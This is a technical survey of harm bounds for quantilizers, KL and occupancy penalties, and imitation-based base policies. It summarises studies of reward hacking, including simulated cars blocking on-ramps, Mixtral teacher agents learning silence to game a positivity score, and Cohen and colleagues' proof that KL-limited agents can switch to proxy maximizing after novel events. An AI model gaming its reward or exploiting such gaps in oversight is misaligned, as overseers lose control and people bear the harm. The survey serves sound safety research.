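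They tested the simpler agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and between one and four good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard reward-maximizing learner averaged a true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, the quantilizers averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, below the ideal of 0.45 that an agent would average by choosing the good tile and the corrupt one equally often. Most of the other tiles were worth only 0.1, which violates the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common.

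### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. They assume the proxy U has a positive correlation r with the true reward V across the states and actions the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but self-driving cars trained to raise it blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers stuck.

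Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, and each is in units of its own reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the two occupancy measures, this time over pairs of states and actions. The agent must also avoid any pair the trusted policy never visits.

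The proof starts by rescaling U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy. Then U − rV has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the agent's occupancy measure can raise this mean to at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. As with Kosoy's result, the number of steps doesn't appear in the bound.

The guarantee of improvement quickly disappears as selection gets stronger. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy is normally distributed. In the one-decision case, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 raises U by 0.8 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 1, so V must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With q = 0.01, U rises by 2.67 standard deviations, but the divergence is 99 and the bound allows V to fall by 4.1. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some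 policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the lower bound positive.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

gain in V ≥ r × (gain in U) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in U)²)

This raises the guarantee for q = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.28 and reduces the worst-case fall for q = 0.01 from 4.1 to 3.6. But both bounds are positive exactly when the gain in U exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the sharper formula doesn't certify improvement for any additional policies.

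The company also has to know the correlation r, which depends on disasters it may never have seen. If the savings figure omits only ordinary blackouts, and these are unrelated to savings, r is 0.995. The original theorem then guarantees that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 improves true value by about $169,000 per plan. Adding the one-in-a-billion disaster that costs $100 billion lowers r to 0.03 and removes the guarantee. A sample of ten thousand plans would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

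### Penalizing actions or occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on differences in action probabilities can give a similar lower bound in general. In the transformer example, the agent that ran it hard on 40 percent of days had a KL divergence from the engineers of only 0.01 nats per decision, but it reached the dangerous level 210 times as often. The distinction disappears if the agent makes only one decision, as when a chatbot gives a single answer, but it returns when the agent holds long conversations or uses tools.

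They compared the penalties in five tasks, the first of which was traffic control. In the second, a policy set lockdown levels during a simulated pandemic, and the proxy left out political downsides. In the third, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. In the fourth, a robot in a small grid could water tomatoes or stand in a sprinkler that made them all look watered. The fifth was to train a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

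| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

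Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the trusted policy. The occupancy penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. Penalizing actions hardly helped in either task. In the insulin task, small changes in each dose added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

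Applying the penalty to occupancy often mattered more than the choice of divergence. A KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9 in the insulin task, nearly as well as the chi-squared penalty, but did much worse than chi-squared in the tomato task, scoring 6.86. These scores are average rewards, so they don't show whether either penalty limits rare disasters.

The comparison also used the best penalty weight for each method. Liu and colleagues object that designers can't choose the weight this way in practice, because that requires the true reward. Their method instead selects r by worst-case performance, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the same five tasks.

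Neither group could calculate the occupancy ratios exactly, so both estimated them from the output of a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell the agent's states and actions from the trusted policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, so agents still visited some states and actions that the trusted policy never did. The theorem gives no guarantee for such agents. Training the discriminator more reduced these visits considerably.

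They also prove that the average error in the estimated ratio shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error bound takes about 16 times as much data. The average is over the trusted policy's states and actions, so it can hide large errors in rare ones. If the trusted policy visits a state one time in a million, an error of 1,000 there adds only 0.001 to the average.

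## How errors in a learned base distribution enter the bound

We have assumed so far that the company knows exactly how often its engineers would write each plan. In practice, it would train a model β on their past plans and quantilize that model, so β would only estimate the trusted policy τ. The bound still holds relative to β, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn from β. The factor 1/q therefore multiplies any harm added by the model's errors, as well as the harm from the engineers' own plans.

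### From the model back to the engineers

Let ε be the total variation distance between β and τ, and suppose that no plan has a hidden cost above c. By the earlier bound for total variation distance, a plan drawn from the model costs at most εc more on average than one written by an engineer. Combining this with the cost bound gives

E_Q[C] ≤ (E_τ[C] + εc)/q.

For blackouts, c is 1 and the engineers' average is one blackout per million plans. With q = 0.01 and an exact model, the ceiling is one blackout per 10,000 plans. An ε of one in a million doubles the ceiling, and an ε of one in a thousand raises it to 10 percent. An ε of 1 percent raises it to 100 percent, so the bound no longer limits the blackout rate. The same calculation works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

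Unlike the quantilizer's original bound, this one gives no limit without a maximum cost, however small ε is. If the worst disaster costs $100 billion, an ε of one in a million adds $100,000 to the model's average cost. It adds up to $10 million to the average cost of a quantilizer with q = 0.01, whose plans save only about $1.27 million each.

### When the proxy selects the mistakes

Suppose the engineers never switch off every line into a city at once, but the model gives such plans a total probability of 0.1 percent. These plans complete the most repairs, so they score highest under U. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of them 1 percent of the time. With q = 0.01 it does so 10 percent of the time, and with q = 0.001 it always does. Best-of-n picks such a plan whenever the batch contains one, which happens 9.5 percent of the time with 100 samples and 63 percent of the time with 1,000.

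With an exact model, the bound on these blackouts would have been zero. The 10 percent figure equals εc/q, so no tighter bound follows from ε alone. The company could also easily miss the error, because 100 random samples from the model would contain none of these plans about 90 percent of the time.

A proxy doesn't have to rank a model's mistakes highest, and if its ranking were unrelated to them, the quantilizer would pick them 0.1 percent of the time for any q. But engineers also want the savings and finished repairs that U rewards. If they never write a plan that would do better on both than the plans they do write, they may not have thought of it, or they may know of a drawback that U leaves out. The second explanation would make high-scoring mistakes more dangerous than average ones.

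### Why ordinary training leaves this error

Developers usually fit a model by minimizing its prediction loss, the average of −ln β(a) over the recorded plans. With enough data, this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence of τ from β, which is Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/β(a)). The sum weights each plan by how often the engineers write it, so a plan they never write adds nothing. Giving such a plan probability raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for the plans they do write.

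In the example, the misplaced 0.1 percent raises the loss by 0.001 nats per plan. After 1,000 recorded plans, the data favour a model without the error by a factor of only 2.7. The opposite mistake is to give a probability of one in a million to a kind of plan that the engineers write 0.1 percent of the time. This raises the loss by 0.0059 nats, almost six times as much, and giving such plans zero probability would make the loss infinite. Yet this mistake is nearly harmless for the cost bound, because it makes every other plan only 0.1 percent more likely.

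Some learning methods deliberately add probability to unseen actions. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounds the KL divergence of an expert from a clone trained on the expert's demonstrations. This divergence would be infinite if the clone gave zero probability to an action the expert takes, so the proof requires the clone to give every action some minimum probability. When there are finitely many states and actions, the clone does this by adding one to the count of each action. If an engineer has 1,000 options in some situation and only ever uses ten, after 10,000 observations the clone still gives the other 990 a total probability of 9 percent. Reducing this to 0.1 percent takes about a million observations.

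Research on best-of-N explains why developers tolerate such errors. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how often an answer's true probability is at least N times the model's. They prove that best-of-N finds good answers when this is rare, and that next-token training makes it rare faster than it lowers the KL divergence. A harm bound depends on the reverse ratio, the model's probability divided by the true one. In the example, the model underestimates the probability of each plan the engineers write by at most 0.1 percent, so its coverage is almost perfect. But the reverse ratio is infinite for the plans that black out the city. Chen and colleagues also point out that one generally can't measure either the KL divergence or the coverage from recordings, because both depend on the unknown true probabilities.

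The error can be much larger than 0.1 percent in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted neural networks to demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks predicted an average action and a spread around it, and the spread shrank to almost nothing in situations far from the demonstrations. If no demonstrator would take the predicted average action there, nearly all of the model's probability is on the wrong actions. Rudner and colleagues replaced the networks with a model whose spread widens away from the data, which made training with a KL penalty more stable. This wouldn't restore a harm bound, though, because a wide spread also covers actions that the demonstrators avoid.

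The company could avoid misplaced probability by reusing old plans. Its records are draws from τ, so choosing at random from the best ten of 1,000 recorded plans keeps the exact ceiling of 100. But old plans may not suit a network that has since changed. To write new plans, a model must give probability to plans that nobody has recorded, and these may include some that the engineers would never write.

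### An error in one direction only

The total variation distance treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but only overestimates can add harm. Suppose the company could guarantee that β(a) ≤ κτ(a) for every plan a and some constant κ. Then

E_Q[C] ≤ E_β[C]/q ≤ κ E_τ[C]/q.

Like the original theorem, this bound holds for any non-negative hidden cost, even one with no maximum. With κ = 2 and q = 0.01, the chance of a blackout is at most one in 5,000.

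A model can satisfy this condition and still be a poor imitation. For example, it might leave out half of what the engineers do and double the probability of the rest. Then κ = 2, but the model's total variation distance from τ is 0.5, which is large enough to make the earlier bound useless.

This condition is hard to target with ordinary training. A loss that penalized overestimates would have to compare β with τ on plans that the model generates. The records don't show how likely the engineers were to write those plans, so someone would have to ask the engineers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator gets a one-sided guarantee in roughly this way, by handing control to the demonstrator when its uncertainty is high.

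### How many demonstrations a guarantee needs

Early results on imitation were discouraging for long tasks. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on a clone's extra cost that grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound for a clone that errs with probability e per step in situations the expert encounters. If each step costs at most 1, the clone costs at most T²e more than the expert over T steps. One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because a mistake can lead to situations that no demonstration covers, where the clone may go wrong at every remaining step. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10.

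Ross and colleagues showed that a learner can do better if it can ask the expert what to do. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner, records what the expert would do in the situations the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data collected. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most u, the learner's extra loss is about uTe, where e is now its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. With u = 1, the earlier figure of 10 falls to 0.1.

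Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the quadratic growth came from the way the older analysis measured error. They consider a learner that picks, from a finite list Π of candidate policies, the one with the lowest prediction loss over whole recorded sequences. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√β(a) − √τ(a))²,

where a is now a complete sequence. If the expert's policy is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ, n recorded sequences give

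D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the sequences doesn't appear in this bound, although the list may have to be much longer if the policy has separate parameters for every step. For an expert who never randomizes, the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible total cost. If each step can cost 1, R grows linearly with the number of steps, and so does the bound.

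The proof works because a clone and an expert who start together see the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. In the experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did no worse relative to their experts in longer episodes.

Foster and colleagues' bound also gives the number of plans the company would need to record. Grouping plans by whether they cause a blackout can't increase D². If the engineers' blackout rate is b, the square root of the model's rate is therefore at most √b + D, and the quantilizer's rate is at most

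(√b + D)²/q.

Suppose the list has a billion candidates and the company wants 95 percent confidence, which makes 2 ln(|Π|/δ) about 47.4. The table below shows how many recorded plans are enough to guarantee at most one blackout in 1,000 when the engineers' rate is one in a million. The last column uses the cruder bound with ε, which is never larger than D.

| q | Plans needed, using D² directly | Plans needed, using ε ≤ D |
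|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,000 | 48 million |
| 0.1 | 590,000 | 4.8 billion |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 590 billion |
| 0.001 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

In the last row, the engineers' own harm uses up the whole allowance. The middle column is much lower because the squared distance shrinks as 1/n, while ε may shrink only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues find a similar pattern for experts who randomize. The term that shrinks more slowly in their bound depends on how much the expert's results vary, and they hardly vary when blackouts are rare.

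Even the middle column is optimistic for a neural network. A small network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, and replacing a billion with that number raises the number of plans from 10 million to nearly 5 trillion. Networks often learn from far less data than such counts suggest, but if the company counts on this, it is relying on experience instead of the theorem.

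The table also assumes that the agent quantilizes once, over complete plans. If it quantilizes each of T decisions separately, the model's error and the engineers' harm may both grow by a factor of (1/q)ᵀ.

### When the engineers aren't on the list

All of these sample sizes depend on realizability, which means that some candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens without this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if the best candidate is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator's distribution, ordinary next-token training may pick one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²H for sequences of H steps. Without a lower limit on the candidates' probabilities, the training can fail completely even though a good candidate exists.

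For example, the best possible model of a year of daily decisions might have a squared distance of one in a million. Leaving aside constant factors, training could return a model with a squared distance of 365 in a million, however much data it used. A quantilizer over whole years with q = 0.01 could then have a 3.7 percent chance of causing a blackout that the engineers would never cause.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth. But the method that avoids it is impractical to compute, and any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has an error that grows at least linearly with H in the worst case. For one simple family of models, they prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false.

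### Measuring the harm directly

The company could test the model directly instead of comparing it with the engineers. If N plans from the model include no harmful ones, its harm rate is at most about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, since a higher rate would have produced at least one harmful plan more than 95 percent of the time. Dividing this bound by q gives a ceiling on the quantilizer's harm rate. At q = 0.01, a ceiling of one in 10,000 requires three million harmless samples. Testing the quantilizer's choices would require only 30,000, but the result would apply only to the U and q tested, while testing the model covers every proxy utility.

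Both tests require someone to recognize harm. If the testers check only for blackouts, they learn nothing about oil spills, so the company gives up the main advantage of a relative harm bound. A simulator might help test for blackouts, but only the kinds it can represent.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of test to language models. They fix one prompt, sample N answers, and have a word list, a classifier or a person label each answer as harmful or not. Their interval is two-sided, so if no answer is harmful, its 95 percent upper limit is about 3.7/N. The lower limit is then zero, so developers can't tell from the interval whether harm is impossible or merely rare.

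To find a better lower limit, they search the tree of possible answers. The search favours branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers, and it adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poorly the search works. In one test, they asked a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for the ingredients of an explosive and labelled an answer harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, which gave an upper limit of 4.9 percent on the probability of harm. With the same budget, the search gave a lower limit of six in ten million.

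The true rate could lie anywhere in that range, whose upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower. The lower limit can refute a claim that a model is safe enough, but a harm bound depends on the upper limit, which the search doesn't improve. The method also covers only one prompt at a time, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate rare harms with far fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. But the estimate's error has no guaranteed bound, and the estimate could be too low if the altered model seldom produces some kind of harm that the original does.

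Developers can also certify a complete system, including its safeguards. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on a given configuration's risk, and the limit holds with a chosen probability. It can also select the configurations that meet an acceptable level of risk, correcting for the number it tests. Without this correction, a developer who tried many configurations would probably find one that passed by luck.

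### Calibrating how far to depart

*Conformal Policy Control* uses a safe policy's past actions, and the loss from each one, to choose the cap on a new policy's density ratio. The designers set only a tolerance α for the average loss.

The method tries caps in increasing order. For each cap, it reweights the recorded losses by how much more or less likely the capped policy is to take each action. It then adds an imaginary observation with the highest possible loss and the highest possible weight, in case the next action is the worst one. It stops before the first cap at which the weighted average loss exceeds α.

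Suppose the company has 10,000 plans from the safe policy, none of which caused a blackout, and sets α at 1 percent. If the capped policy's largest density ratio is 100, the imaginary blackout gets a weight of 100, and the real plans' weights total about 10,000. The weighted average is just under 1 percent, so the method accepts this cap. If α were one in 10,000, the method would need about a million harmless plans to accept the same cap.

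The theorem bounds the expected loss by α + max(α, B − α) × s, where B is the largest possible loss and s is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different observation is left out. If α is 1 percent, B is 1 and s is 1 percent, the bound is about 2 percent. The bound applies to the average loss over possible records and situations, so it doesn't give 95 percent confidence for the record the company actually has. The theorem also requires the safe policy's risk to be within α and the situations to keep coming from the same distribution. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

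In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles designing biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. With tolerances above 0.6, the capped model did slightly better than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Another experiment used a tolerance of 0.2. These levels are reasonable when a failure wastes one test, but they are far higher than a power company would accept.

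The safe policy in this method can be a trained model, as long as its probabilities are available and its own record is good. It doesn't have to copy anyone accurately. The tolerance α covers only the losses in the record, but the cap also limits every other harm, recorded or not, to a multiple of the safe policy's rate.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use similar calibration to repair a different theorem. Their method blocks a language model's next token if the probability of a safe final answer would fall below a threshold. The theorem bounds how often the method interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway, but its proof requires the exact probability. A learned estimate may break this guarantee, so they choose the threshold using fresh examples of safe answers. This restores a bound on needless interference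 but doesn't bound harm.

### What "trusted" can mean for a model trained on the web

The engineers are a definite group with a track record, but it is less clear whose behaviour τ describes when a model is trained on text from the web. If τ is the behaviour of everyone who wrote the text, it includes fraudsters, vandals and novelists who write about sabotage. A perfect model would reproduce them all at their true rates, so ε would be zero but the trusted harm might be intolerable. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers an unsafe training distribution a more important problem than the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety.

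The post suggests narrowing the distribution with a prompt saying that the writer is a good person who wants to do the task. It concedes that the model might then imitate someone who only believes they are good. If the prompt also says the writer is extremely capable, the plans could be better, but the model might imitate a brilliant biologist whose invention turns out to make engineered pandemics easier. There is also no true distribution of plans by "a good and extremely capable person" to compare the model with, so nobody can measure ε.

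The company could instead train the web model further on its engineers' plans. This gives τ a clear meaning again, but the model may keep some of its earlier behaviour. If it writes as an engineer 99.9 percent of the time and as a saboteur in a thriller the rest, the misplaced probability is again 0.1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could then choose the saboteur's plans every time.

Another option is to treat the trained model itself as the trusted policy. Then β equals τ by definition, and the original cost bound applies without any learning error. The company then needs to know the model's own rate of harm. A model can write plans for testing much faster than people can, but the company still has to find out what each plan would do to the network.

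## Optimizing against a Bayesian imitator

When a model misplaces some probability, a better learner may not fix the problem. Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal imitator that considers every demonstrator a computer could simulate and weighs them by Bayes' rule. Their agent maximizes a proxy utility while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator small. They proved that once something new happens, a modest limit on this divergence can let the agent maximize the proxy almost perfectly, even if the demonstrator would never act that way.

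### Close to the imitator, far from the engineers

The paper begins with an example that has only two outcomes. As in the earlier case of misplaced probability, suppose the engineers never cause a blackout but the imitator causes one 0.1 percent of the time. The engineers' KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the engineers is infinite, because it sometimes causes a blackout and they never do.

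Training keeps the imitator close to the engineers, and a KL limit keeps the agent close to the imitator, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent is close to the engineers. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which ensures for ordinary distances that two points close to a third are also close to each other.

The earlier formula for KL limits shows that an agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 4.6 nats can raise the blackout rate from 0.1 percent to about 75 percent. The damage therefore depends on which behaviours the imitator does not rule out.

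### Program length as a measure of simplicity

To find out which behaviours these are, Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the programs that can predict the next item in a sequence from the items so far. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes it. "Switch off every line" has a low complexity, however many lines there are. A list of 1,000 random switch settings has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because no program that outputs the list is much shorter than the list.

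The theory treats the agent's history as one sequence of actions and observations. Trusted engineers choose the first actions, and the learner imitates them by predicting what they would do next. If a program of n bits describes the engineers exactly, the imitator gives any sequence of their actions at least 2⁻ⁿ times its true probability. The engineers' total KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most n ln 2 nats, however long they work, so the average error per decision shrinks towards zero.

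### Hypotheses that match the engineers and then switch

The main theorem concerns unprecedented events. An event E is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as "demand has passed 10,000 megawatts". Suppose E has just happened for the first time. Let U be a computable utility function that scores whole histories between 0 and 1, and choose any target v below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve according to its own model of the world. Then there is a policy P with an expected utility above v and

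KL(P‖β) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d.

Here β is the imitator, h is the probability the learner gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for a small amount of extra code. The divergence covers all of the agent's remaining actions. The published theorem divides by ln 2 where its proof supports multiplying, so its limit is about twice as loose. The formula does not depend on what the engineers would do after E.

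The proof takes any program that predicts the engineers and constructs a second program that runs the original until E happens, then searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it. The second program is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

Until E happens, the original and its twin make identical predictions, so each observation multiplies their weights by the same factor. So when E happens, the twin still has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Every program has a twin, so the twins together hold at least that share of the total weight, and from then on they all predict the same policy P. The imitator averages over its hypotheses, so no sequence of future actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under P as under the imitator. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the theorem.

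Suppose a twin needed only 20 extra bits, which is unrealistically few. Its weight would be about one millionth of the original's. A million careful plans from days of lower demand wouldn't change that ratio, because both programs predicted them all equally well. On the first day of record demand, the imitator would assign a probability of about one in a million to the engineers suddenly maximizing U for ever. The agent could do so with certainty, and its KL divergence from the imitator would be 13.9 nats.

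The agent incurs this penalty only once. The imitator conditions on the agent's actions as if the engineers had chosen them, so after a few maximizing actions it assigns a higher probability to further ones. The agent can also save its whole KL allowance until a suitable event occurs, because copying the imitator adds no KL divergence.

The bound includes the term K(v × h) because the search needs a target value at which to stop. Specifying the tiny probability h exactly could take a very long program, but any round number slightly below the best achievable value will do. If h is around 2 to the power of minus one billion, roughly 40 bits specify its order of magnitude, and seven more bring the target within 1 percent of the best achievable value. This term alone adds about 33 nats to the bound.

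A tighter KL limit makes switching less likely but doesn't rule it out. If Δ is 100 bits, following P with certainty takes up to 69 nats of KL divergence, but an agent with a limit of 4.6 nats can still follow P about 7 percent of the time. If the twins were the only hypotheses that predicted P, a ceiling of 100 on the density ratio would be much stricter, limiting the agent's probability of following P to at most 100 times 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the imitator's probability of P, which other hypotheses could raise.

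### Why more data barely helps

The number of recorded actions doesn't appear in the bound. More records improve the imitator in familiar situations, and they also rule out some of the simplest events that could trigger a switch. For example, once demand has passed 10,000 megawatts, that event can no longer trigger one, and the next event may take a longer program to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is unprecedented at step T and about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple number ahead.

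The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent must wait for such a number, so the agent might not last that long. But reaching the next step is also an unprecedented event. An ordinary step number t takes little more than log₂ t bits to describe, so even if the agent relied on this event, a thousand times more data would raise the penalty for switching by only about ten bits, or 7 nats.

Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets. They conclude that developers who want a base policy for restraining an agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation. Instead, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

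### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In 2024 they tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model much weaker than those of 2026. An agent played a teacher in a conversation with a student. The Mixtral base model wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator. A small classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

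The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty on every token, but had trouble setting it. A low penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning much at all. They therefore built a network with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

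The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agents spent much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Ten nats were too few to do this or to force empty replies reliably, but the agent still used nearly all of them to move towards silence.

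GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

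The experiment supports the idea that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour, which an agent can find and amplify. It doesn't support the theorem's other main idea, that nearly optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The conversations also had no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for, and nobody varied the amount of training data, so the experiment didn't test the claim that more data barely helps.

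The evidence that imitation errors caused the problem is indirect. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent diverged more from the source of Mixtral's data than from Mixtral, but they didn't count such conversations. At 20 nats, the frequency is one in 485 million, so the budget might have allowed the silence even if the base model had imitated human writers perfectly.

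### Budgets per token and per conversation

The KL divergence for a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens. Developers usually work with the individual terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives a formula for each token in the common RLHF arrangement, where the reward arrives at the end of an answer but the penalty is spread across its tokens.

A low average divergence per token can be misleading. Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved that average. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Once an agent has used the divergence needed to switch to silence, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit.

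Ten nats over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token. At the same rate, an agent that writes 65,536 tokens could diverge by 2,560 nats. That would be enough for a twin almost 3,700 bits longer than the original program, so a per-token limit can eventually allow a switch even if Δ is large.

A penalty with a fixed weight has a similar weakness. The earlier ceiling of exp(1/λ) on the density ratio holds when the agent's total utility lies between 0 and 1. If the agent can earn up to 1 for each of n replies, the ceiling rises to exp(n/λ). With λ = 0.2, a 69-nat switch incurs a penalty of about 14. If switching raises the reward by 0.1 per reply, the total gain matches the penalty after about 140 replies.

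A LessWrong commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, so that a high-level summary of the text would have to look normal as well as the individual tokens. With an exact base, a limit on the whole text's divergence would do this automatically, because a summary can't diverge more than the text it summarizes. With a learned base, the limit doesn't guarantee that the summary would look normal compared with summaries of text real people write. A participant in another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, thought that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still exploit its reward while writing fluent paragraphs.

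### Does the theorem apply to real systems?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results, but they regard the theory as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning. Their proof also works for any Bayesian learner, even one that considers far fewer programs, as long as each hypothesis has a twin that switches at E and has a prior weight that isn't much lower.

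A learner could avoid the theorem by excluding the twins, but it would then be wrong about engineers, who do sometimes change their behaviour when something new happens, such as a change in the law. Excluding only the harmful changes is difficult without a description of harm.

Neural networks may not favor short programs as Solomonoff induction does. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction, but this is a hypothesis. The cloned policies that Rudner and colleagues studied became extremely confident far from their training data instead of keeping many possibilities open. Such a model might rule out the maximizing policy, but it might also rule out what the demonstrator would do.

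The theorem also shows only that a KL limit permits a nearly optimal policy, which training might never find. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no reward for a plan that begins after an event absent from its training. The danger is greater for an agent that can work out such a plan in advance, and Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that can recognize strategies for taking control of its reward.

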